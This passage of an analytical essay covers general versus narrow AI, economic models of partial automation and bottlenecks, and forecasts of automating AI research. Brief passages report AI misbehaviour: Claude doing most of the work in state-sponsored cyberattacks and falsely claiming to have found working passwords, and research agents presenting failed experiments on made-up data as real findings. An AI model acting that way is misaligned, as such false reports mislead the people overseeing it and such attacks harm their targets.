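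Evidence on how well current systems generalise is mixed, so a general-purpose model may also need training in management, though probably much less than a system trained from scratch would.

### The cost of dividing a task

Linking 20 specialised systems would take 190 connections if every pair needed its own. A shared format reduces this to 20, one for each system, and systems that can process ordinary language can use it as that format. But a shared language does not help if one system leaves out information that another needs.

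A general system is most likely to have an advantage over several specialised ones when a task spans more than one field. Suppose a divorcing couple own a house, two pensions and a shop. A tax system can calculate the tax on any proposed division, and a legal system can judge whether a court would accept it. The best division depends on both, and perhaps on whether the couple can bear to keep running the shop together. The two systems would have to exchange many proposals, while a system competent in both fields could consider everything together.

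In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams in 180 combinations of model, task and organisation. On a financial analysis task that divides easily into parallel parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The agents in a team used general-purpose models, so the losses came from dividing the work. Teams of truly narrow systems would have a further problem, because no member would understand the others' fields.

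### The price of one system against many

Training one general model is cheaper than training many specialised systems if many tasks can share it. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay, criticises the idea that companies would train a new system from scratch for every task in the economy. In its invented example, each separate system costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task it is adapted to.

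| Number of tasks | Separate systems | One general model, adapted to each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

In this example, companies can automate almost nothing until someone pays for the general model, and soon afterwards they can automate almost everything. Hanson had expected progress to come in many small pieces. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts a somewhat less sudden change in reality, because models become more general gradually. It guesses that a model that can automate nearly everything will take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as one that can automate a few valuable tasks.

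The example depends on separate systems costing almost as much as the general model. If each cost $10 billion instead, building them separately would be cheaper for up to 110 tasks. Many useful narrow systems cost far less than that.

Specialised models tend to be cheaper to run, since a large general model uses much of its computation on abilities that a simple task does not need. Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia estimate in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Suppose a firm pays 10 cents per request for a general model and could spend $1 million on a specialised one that costs 1 cent per request. It would recover the $1 million after about 11 million requests. A bank that sorts millions of messages a month would soon reach that number, but a small law firm never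 would.

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for a 2022 essay prize, offers a bet that 1,000 different narrow networks would beat one general system at any real business or military objective, given the same training data and computing power. I know of no test on those terms. Requiring equal data and computing power removes much of the general model's commercial advantage, because its developer can spread one huge training bill over millions of customers and the maker of a narrow system usually can't.

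### Comparisons on the same tasks

General-purpose models have overtaken dedicated systems in translation, and something similar happened in competitive programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares OpenAI's general model o1 with o1-ioi, a version prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI gave o1-ioi extra training in coding, and engineers wrote a procedure that generated thousands of candidate programs for each problem, grouped similar ones and chose up to 50 to submit.

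On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, the preparation raised the model's rating from 1,673 to 2,214. OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2,724 without the handwritten procedure. It also scored high enough on the olympiad problems for a gold medal, while o1-ioi had placed in the 49th percentile under the same submission limit. The comparison does not isolate the effect of generality, because o3 was a more advanced model and had also been trained extensively on code.

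Medicine allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can test a medical model against the general model it was made from. Jeong and colleagues did this in 2024 with medical questions. When they gave both versions a few worked examples, the medical version did better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest. The general models had presumably been trained on much of the medical literature already.

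Medical training seems to help more with images. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) says that its medical model classified findings on chest X-rays 15.5% to 18.1% better than the general model it was based on. The medical model only approached the performance of systems built for particular tasks, which fits the lead that specialised systems hold in radiology and driving.

Some specialised systems are still far ahead of general-purpose models. After a chess tournament between general-purpose models in August 2025, Magnus Carlsen estimated the strength of the winner, o3, at about 1,200 rating points. That is the level of a casual club player, while the best chess programs are rated above 3,500. Newer models may well play better, but an agent that can use a computer can win more easily by downloading a chess program and using its moves. Together, the agent and the program are superhuman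 at chess, even if the model's own play is mediocre.

### Which predictions held?

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but he concedes that language models provide many such services with a single technology. He had also argued that putting every ability into one system would be needlessly complicated. He now considers this argument significantly weakened, though not defeated. He still sees little value in general agents but thinks companies will probably build them.

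His services model is a better description of how people use AI than of how companies build it. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training, instructions and tools. As *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* puts it, "Generality facilitates specialization." Many products also divide work between agents. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which its model Claude Opus 4 gave parts of a question to several copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. In the company's own tests, this system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone, though such systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat.

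Drexler can fairly count such a team as a set of services, but it is weak evidence that narrow systems can add up to a general one. Its members are general-purpose models, and their breadth is much of what makes them easy to coordinate. There is better evidence for his separation of learning from use, since most deployed models still have fixed weights and their developers retrain them separately.

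Yudkowsky's expectation that one simple method would produce ability in many fields has held up better than Hanson's expectation that each field would need its own components. But turning that broad ability into reliable work has taken a lot of the detailed effort Hanson predicted, including marking schemes written by experts, software tools and training material for particular industries. Several companies now have broad models of similar strength, although Yudkowsky thought one laboratory might leave the others far behind.

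It is too early to judge whether one more insight, perhaps into how a model could keep learning, would close most of the remaining gaps or whether each gap will need its own solution. Nobody has tested the boldest part of the services model. AI systems already help to build other AI systems, but people still choose most of the projects, supply missing data and decide whether the result is good enough. In a fair test, a collection of systems would have to turn a request for an unfamiliar kind of work, like the port's crane scheduler, into a working service without that help.

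## How much a less than general system could change the economy and society

An electric motor can only turn a shaft, yet it changed factories, kitchens and railways because so many activities need something turned. DeepMind's Gato was far more general but had no noticeable effect on the economy, since hardly anyone needed a system that did its tasks no better than existing programs. A system's effects depend mostly on how much other activity relies on what it does and on whether people use it, so its generality is a poor guide to how large they will be.

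### Transformative AI

Some researchers define advanced AI by its effects and leave open how general it is. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

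- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at a similar cost to people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a technology for surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

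Only the second condition requires AI to work in many fields, and even that one does not require AGI. Because pay differs so much between countries, a system that took over well-paid office work might do a minority of the world's jobs but account for half of its wages. Karnofsky wanted a term for AI that lacked many human abilities but could, for instance, speed up one very important area of science.

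Karnofsky's standard for "transformative AI" is extremely high. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation for which he wrote, later published a note explaining that it meant something much larger than people usually mean by a "transformative technology". Others have used "transformative AI" differently. One 2018 definition, based on a system's abilities rather than its effects, covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, and so would include GPT-3.

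Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reduce the confusion by separating three levels.

| Level | Effect on society | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
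| Radically transformative | The same breadth, with radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, whatever its motivation or resources. Nuclear weapons meet this condition because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them. Electricity meets it because switching it off would now kill a great many people. Karnofsky's definition matches only the top level, so a technology as important as electricity would not count as transformative under it.

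The levels do not have to arrive in order. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that nuclear weapons did not lead to anything broader, and they think a radically transformative system could appear without milder ones as a warning. They also note that a cluster of technologies caused the industrial revolution, with no single one clearly responsible. AI could likewise have radical effects through many separate systems, like the services in Drexler's model.

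Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives examples of how AI could transform society without being highly general. Narrow AI might make energy so cheap that scarcity ended, or a dictatorship might use AI to defeat its rivals and stay in power indefinitely. These examples show the idea is coherent, but they are not evidence that any existing kind of narrow system could do such things.

### How far AlphaFold's effects have spread

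DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a narrow system with wide uses. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2020, biologists had worked out fewer than 200,000 structures in about half a century. That year AlphaFold reached near-experimental accuracy on many proteins, and by July 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published predictions for more than 200 million. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

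Researchers have used AlphaFold's predictions in projects on malaria vaccines, antibiotic resistance and enzymes that break down plastic. AlphaFold can help in all these areas without any knowledge of malaria or plastic, because the biologists working in them need protein structures and can supply the rest of the knowledge themselves.

Its effect on medicine has been smaller, since a protein's shape is only one of the things drug developers need to know. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because they don't work in patients or turn out to be unsafe, and a protein's shape is seldom enough to predict either problem. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including one year to find the structure of its target. Predicting the structure instantly would save only that year, however accurate the prediction.

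AlphaFold has probably changed structural biology for good, so it is arguably narrowly transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat an effect on the productivity of the whole economy as a key sign of the middle level, but nobody has detected one from AlphaFold. The drug example suggests this is because the other steps in a process soon limit the gains when a system does one step very well.

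### The arithmetic of partial automation

The same limit applies to an economy in which AI does some kinds of work but not others. Suppose half of all labour goes to tasks at which AI makes workers 100 times more productive, and the other half goes to tasks at which AI doesn't help. Suppose also that workers can move freely between the two kinds of task, and that labour is the only input.

The result depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. At one extreme, the economy needs both in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Employers then move people out of the improved tasks until the two outputs match again. One worker with AI keeps up with 100 without it, so 100 of every 101 workers end up in the unimproved tasks. The share of workers there rises from 50% to about 99%, and total output grows in the same proportion, to 1.98 times its earlier level. Nearly all the gain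 comes from the work that the reassigned workers do in their new jobs.

In a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, more of one kind of work can make up for less of the other. With equal shares, total output is the square root of the two outputs multiplied together. The best division of workers is still half and half, so one output grows 100-fold, the other stays the same, and the total grows by a factor of √100, or 10.

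These cases correspond to values of 0 and 1 for σ, the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for code and the human effort around it. For other values, output rises by a factor of:

(½ × 100^(σ−1) + ½)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Rise in total output | Workers left in the improved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.98 times | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 times | 4% |
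| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 9% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 times | 50% |
| 2 | 50.5 times | 99% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 100 times | 100% |

The AI is equally capable in every row. At low values of σ, improving it further would hardly help. Even infinite productivity in half of all tasks would multiply output by only 2 at σ = 0, 2.7 at σ = 0.3 and 4 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 or above, output could grow without limit.

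In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ at 0.3 for the American economy. They rely partly on estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7 and should be higher than σ for individual tasks. They also cite the share of income that goes to the owners of computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computers became far more powerful and widespread. If computing could easily replace other inputs, one would expect businesses to spend a growing share of their money on it.

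This evidence comes from technologies that could do far less than current AI. Substitution also tends to get easier with time, as customers change what they buy and firms redesign their work. An elasticity of substitution that fits the past 50 years could therefore be too low for a system that offers new ways to get the same result.

#### Whether workers can move

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if everyone stays in their present kind of work, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% even at σ = 0.5, because software makes up only about 2% of the economy. On the same assumption, infinite productivity in all the work people do at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, would add less than 20% at σ = 0.3.

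Gains are much larger if workers replaced by AI can move to the remaining tasks. The table covers the cases where they can and cannot, assuming σ = 0.3 and infinite productivity in the automated tasks.

| Share of work automated | Rise in output if workers stay put | Rise in output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

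The figures in the last column are upper limits, because a displaced accountant cannot simply become a nurse, and production also requires land, materials and buildings. But they show that a less than general system could in principle be radically transformative. World income per person has risen a little more than tenfold since the early stages of the industrial revolution, and automating 90% of work could raise it by more than that if people could do the remaining 10%.

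They also show that output depends heavily on the last few tasks. Going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by 27 again, as much as going from zero to 90%. A system competent in several professions might therefore add modestly to output, while one only somewhat broader might add enormously.

### Bottlenecks and the cost disease

Economists have studied this pattern since the 1960s, when William Baumol noticed that industries with fast-growing productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farms produce far more food per worker than they did a century ago, so food is cheap and farming is a small part of GDP. Teaching and nursing have become more expensive by comparison and take a larger share. This is Baumol's "cost disease", and it also appears in the worked example, where at σ = 0.5 the improved tasks fall from half of all spending to 9%. The Gradient's *Why transformative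 artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson finding that uneven innovation across industries has slowed American productivity growth.

Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the cost disease to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ is below 1), and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero, but the economy keeps growing at a steady rate and labour still earns about two-thirds of all income. This is because automated goods become so cheap that most spending goes on the few things people still make.

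The result depends on the pace of automation. Aghion and colleagues chose a pace for illustration, and they say that economists do not know enough to predict the actual one. If machines took over every task within a limited time, labour would no longer limit growth, which could become explosive.

Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate the pace of economic change from history. They estimate that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, total factor productivity in American businesses, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, would have grown 87% less since then. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. However, they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks had been automated, and they call their numbers preliminary.

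They then ran the model forward under two assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would otherwise have been. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second run, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The second run is an extreme case because it starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

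*Past Automation and Future A.I.* also reports two forecasts for the next decade that use a similar approach. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of his figures, estimated 0.7. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by less than 1% under the first forecast and about 7% under the second.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will not speed up much until the vast majority of weak links, or bottlenecks, are gone. Conversable Economist, in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), agrees and stresses that Jones still expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), accepts much of the reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because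 he expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. People who agree that bottlenecks exist can therefore differ about growth by a factor of ten or more, depending on how soon they expect AI to remove them.

### Work the economy can do without

Some tasks that AI cannot do would not hold back economic growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work, such as the arts, hospitality, design and perhaps customer support, can stay fixed in amount while the economy keeps growing, and its price stays within bounds. A shortage of musicians, for example, would not stop people from building power stations.

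Restrepo models a world that already has AGI and ever more computing power. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, and output then grows as fast as computing power. If AI also does the science, output grows faster still, but it explodes only if computing power does. Some supplementary work may stay with people because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

In this world, no one earns more than it would cost to replace them with computers. If doing all human work took as much computing power as the economy already has, labour's share of income could be at most half. If the economy's computing power then grew 100 times, the maximum share would fall to about 1%. Average wages would stop rising with the rest of the economy, but they would still be higher than before AGI, as long as computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources.

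Restrepo distinguishes work that is a bottleneck to growth from work that isn't, so a less than general system could remove every limit on growth without being able to write a novel or run a restaurant. But the bottlenecks are so varied, and include so much physical work, that a system able to handle them all would be close to AGI. AI could also take over most customer support and put many people out of work while adding little to growth.

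Workers could struggle during the transition to such a world, even if that world is rich. Restrepo finds that if computing power is the scarce resource, automation spreads gradually and wages change smoothly. If better algorithms are the scarce resource, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's wages, while those whose work is still a bottleneck earn a premium until it is automated too. Present-day AI looks more like the second case, because it has made sudden gains in particular fields.

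### Broad automation, slow diffusion or a few decisive fields

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI's largest economic effects will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy. Many AI companies instead emphasise scientific breakthroughs. Erdil and Barnett estimate that spending on research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while the accumulation of equipment, buildings and other capital accounts for about half. They also think that a researcher's job requires so many abilities, including handling equipment and working with colleagues, that AI able to do all of it could do most other jobs.

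The bottleneck models support their emphasis on breadth. Their estimate for research is less secure, because it is hard to trace all the benefits of an idea. New equipment, for example, raises productivity partly because of inventions that make it better than the old equipment. A narrow system that sped up research could therefore matter more than the one-fifth figure suggests, although AlphaFold shows how the other stages of development can limit its effect.

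Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect large effects too, but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies. They distinguish three stages: the invention of methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own delays, and the speed of adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change. Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once firms had rebuilt factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

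On this view, a more general system would not necessarily spread faster, because a hospital's legal duties do not depend on how capable its software is. But generality could remove some of the delay. An AI agent can use the same software, documents and email as the person it helps, whereas firms had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electric motors. The remaining delays come mostly from law, trust and responsibility, and they differ greatly between fields.

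Delays in adopting AI may be shortest in war and crime. Criminals don't need a regulator's approval, and an army at war will accept an unreliable weapon if it is better than the alternative. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that AI guidance had raised the hit rate of some Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, hitting a target would take fewer than two drones on average, instead of five to ten. The guidance takes over for the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. This software is very narrow, since it only has to recognise a target and steer towards it.

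In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, though Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. Claude is a general-purpose model, but the attackers mostly needed its skill in one field, computer security.

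Jones explains why an AI that is capable in only a few fields might still do serious harm. When a process needs every step to work, improving one step adds little, but breaking one can stop the whole process. An AI that was superhuman only at software could not multiply economic output, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Bottlenecks slow the benefits of a less than general system while making some of its dangers worse. Defenders can reduce the danger by using the same system to find and repair weak points first.

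### Effects on firms and workers so far

Surveys give very different figures for how many firms use AI, largely because their questions differ. In McKinsey's mid-2025 global survey, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. That autumn, the US Census Bureau, whose sample includes many small firms, found that about 10% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. When the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, the figure rose to about 17%.

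Few firms reported large gains from AI. In the McKinsey survey, 39% of respondents reported any effect on their organisation's operating profit, and most of those put it below 5%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

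Bick, Blandin and Deming found in a late-2024 survey of Americans that workers who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Users saved about 3% of their time, but their earnings and recorded hours had hardly changed, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. These workers were using the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do much less than present-day agents.

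The clearest sign of harm to workers is among the young. In a 2025 study across all occupations, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose payroll data also showed the fall in young software developers' employment, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same jobs did not see a similar fall. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them, which makes AI a more plausible cause. But the decline began as interest rates were rising, and a 2025 study by the Budget Lab at Yale found that the overall mix of American jobs was not changing unusually fast.

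These effects are far smaller than the productivity gains from electricity, as one would expect at an early stage under both Narayanan and Kapoor's account and the bottleneck models. Heavy users can help distinguish the two explanations, because people who have fully adopted AI should have large gains in finished products if slow adoption is the only obstacle. In Demirer and colleagues' study, however, even developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools gained far less in releases than in code. Bottlenecks therefore seem to limit even enthusiastic adopters, at least in software. Reorganising the work may remove some of them, as it did in electrified factories, but others will last until AI can also decide what is worth building and judge whether it is ready.

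## Automating AI research before other professions

Many forecasts treat AI research separately from other professions because a system that automated it would help to build its own successor. That successor might be able to give tax advice, practise law and design drugs, whereas automating tax advice would just make tax advice cheaper. In these forecasts, AI research is the one job that a less general system might need to master before a general system follows.

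The statistician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in 1965. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Good's machine already surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Present-day versions start with a system that may be good at little except AI research, and they depend on four claims:

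1. AI can automate AI research without being fully general.
2. Automation makes the research much faster.
3. Faster research keeps producing more capable systems, even though computing power is limited and improvements get harder to find.
4. Those systems are good at much more than AI research.

Each of these claims could be true even if the next one is false. For example, a company could automate all its research, and the AI systems doing it could still spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

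People usually call this process "recursive self-improvement", but they use the term for anything from a tool that helps its developers to an AI that builds its successor alone. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prefer "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stop growing.

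### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, divides the route into milestones, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach them. The table lists four of these milestones and the generality each seems to require.

| Milestone | Definition | Generality required |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Most kinds of coding at an AI company |
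| Superhuman AI researcher | It can fully automate AI research and development | All the work of one profession |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | It is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Full generality |
| Superintelligence | It is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | Full generality, with higher performance |

An automated coder is defined by whether a company would rather lose its human coders than the AI, so a system could qualify without being able to do all the coding. Similarly, an architect's office might rather lose its draughtsmen than its computers, even if the draughtsmen could still draw a few things that the computers could not. Getting from a superhuman AI researcher to a top-expert-dominating AI could also take a lot of work that does little for AI research, such as fixing the AI's poor vision.

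In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. The project's next update added evidence from productivity gains and revenue, and reported slightly earlier dates with somewhat more confidence. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from an automated coder to superintelligence has been 1.5 years, and Lifland's has been 2 years. If they are right, the period in which AI can do AI research but not most other professions will be very short.

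The predicted dates depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives the example of a setting in the AI Futures Model that controls whether the growth of time horizons speeds up. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR doubts that time horizons are defined well enough to determine whether their growth is speeding up, and prefers direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work. Its own model is simpler because it treats coding and research judgement as a single skill. It therefore predicts when AI will automate research, but not how fast progress will be afterwards.

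### How general must an AI researcher be?

AI research suits automation because nearly all of it happens on computers, many results come with a score, and the people who build the systems know the work well. One test, CORE-Bench, measures whether a model can reproduce a paper's published results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

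Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which results are worth pursuing. Researchers call this judgement "research taste", which includes choosing questions, designing experiments that can answer them, and knowing when to give up. In the AI Futures Model, the speed at which AI's taste improves with training has by far the most influence on the pace of progress after research is automated. Kokotajlo sets this value at 3.0 and a colleague sets it at 2.1. Using the lower value in Kokotajlo's version lengthens the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years, according to the AI Futures Project.

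#### Two papers that the agents could not write

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested taste and engineering together. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an AI agent. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for running experiments, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

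The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. They also proposed research directions very similar to those the authors had chosen. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them made up for the purpose, and then presented the failures as real findings.

Most of the mistakes were in managing the project. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They finished with more than half of the money unspent and hours to spare. Automated reviewers raised many of the faults that the authors later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Their papers also exceeded the length limits, so the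 conference could have rejected them for that alone.

This is a small test, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Poorly chosen software around the model could also have limited its performance. To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding software for its models, and found nearly all the same failures. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the result may understate what the best agents can do.

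A test at Anthropic was more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. The results are compatible, since a system can be good at single decisions and still run a week-long project badly if it doesn't notice its poor choices and recover from them.

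#### One field, many abilities

AI research requires more generality than coding, though perhaps not much more in some respects. A company could train a model to judge research ideas by having it predict which of the company's past experiments worked. That judgement might be excellent for AI research but useless for choosing a legal strategy. Managing an AI laboratory's computers is also a much narrower job than managing people.

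Kirgis and colleagues found failures in following instructions, using the available time and noticing when a plan isn't working, all skills that nearly every profession requires. A superhuman AI researcher would therefore resemble the automated tax adviser, with many kinds of ability but only one field of work, which would make it domain-general AI rather than AGI.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to expect something like this. Heaven reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that Pachocki does not think systems will be as smart as people in every way by 2028, but argues that they can still transform the world.

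### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic published its first "R&D Automation Index" in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

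Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model chose the level.

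Anthropic's own models did both the research and the rating, and nobody outside the company has published a check. The sample also comes from written records, so it probably misses conversations in which a team drops a project or changes its aim. The rise since February is more convincing than the exact figure, because a constant bias in the ratings would affect both months.

The share of tasks Claude leads does not show how much it speeds up research. If the 26% of work it leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, researchers would work only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), with all else unchanged. The actual speedup could be lower because researchers still have to supervise Claude, or higher because it also saves them time on tasks it does not lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become a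 bottleneck at Anthropic.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day at customer prices.

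These figures measure only how much agents work. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. An intern who needs this much help can still be useful, and OpenAI's definition allows for it, but researchers differ from interns largely in the kind of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking.

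More experiments per researcher would be better evidence of faster progress. OpenAI recorded its highest figure yet in August, but its computing power had also grown, so agents cannot explain the whole increase. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release, and concludes that the available evidence cannot be used to reliably measure or forecast automated AI research.

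### When each improvement speeds up the next

Even if AI did all the research, progress might not keep accelerating, because easy improvements tend to come first and each further gain may take more work. Forecasters express the returns to research effort as a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency doubles when developers can get the same capability from half as much computing power.

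A common model of research, which Cunningham and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones, shows where r comes from. If R is the research effort at a given moment and A is software efficiency, A grows at the rate:

g = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how fast discoveries get harder as the software improves. The returns to research are r = λ/β. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), which increases over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

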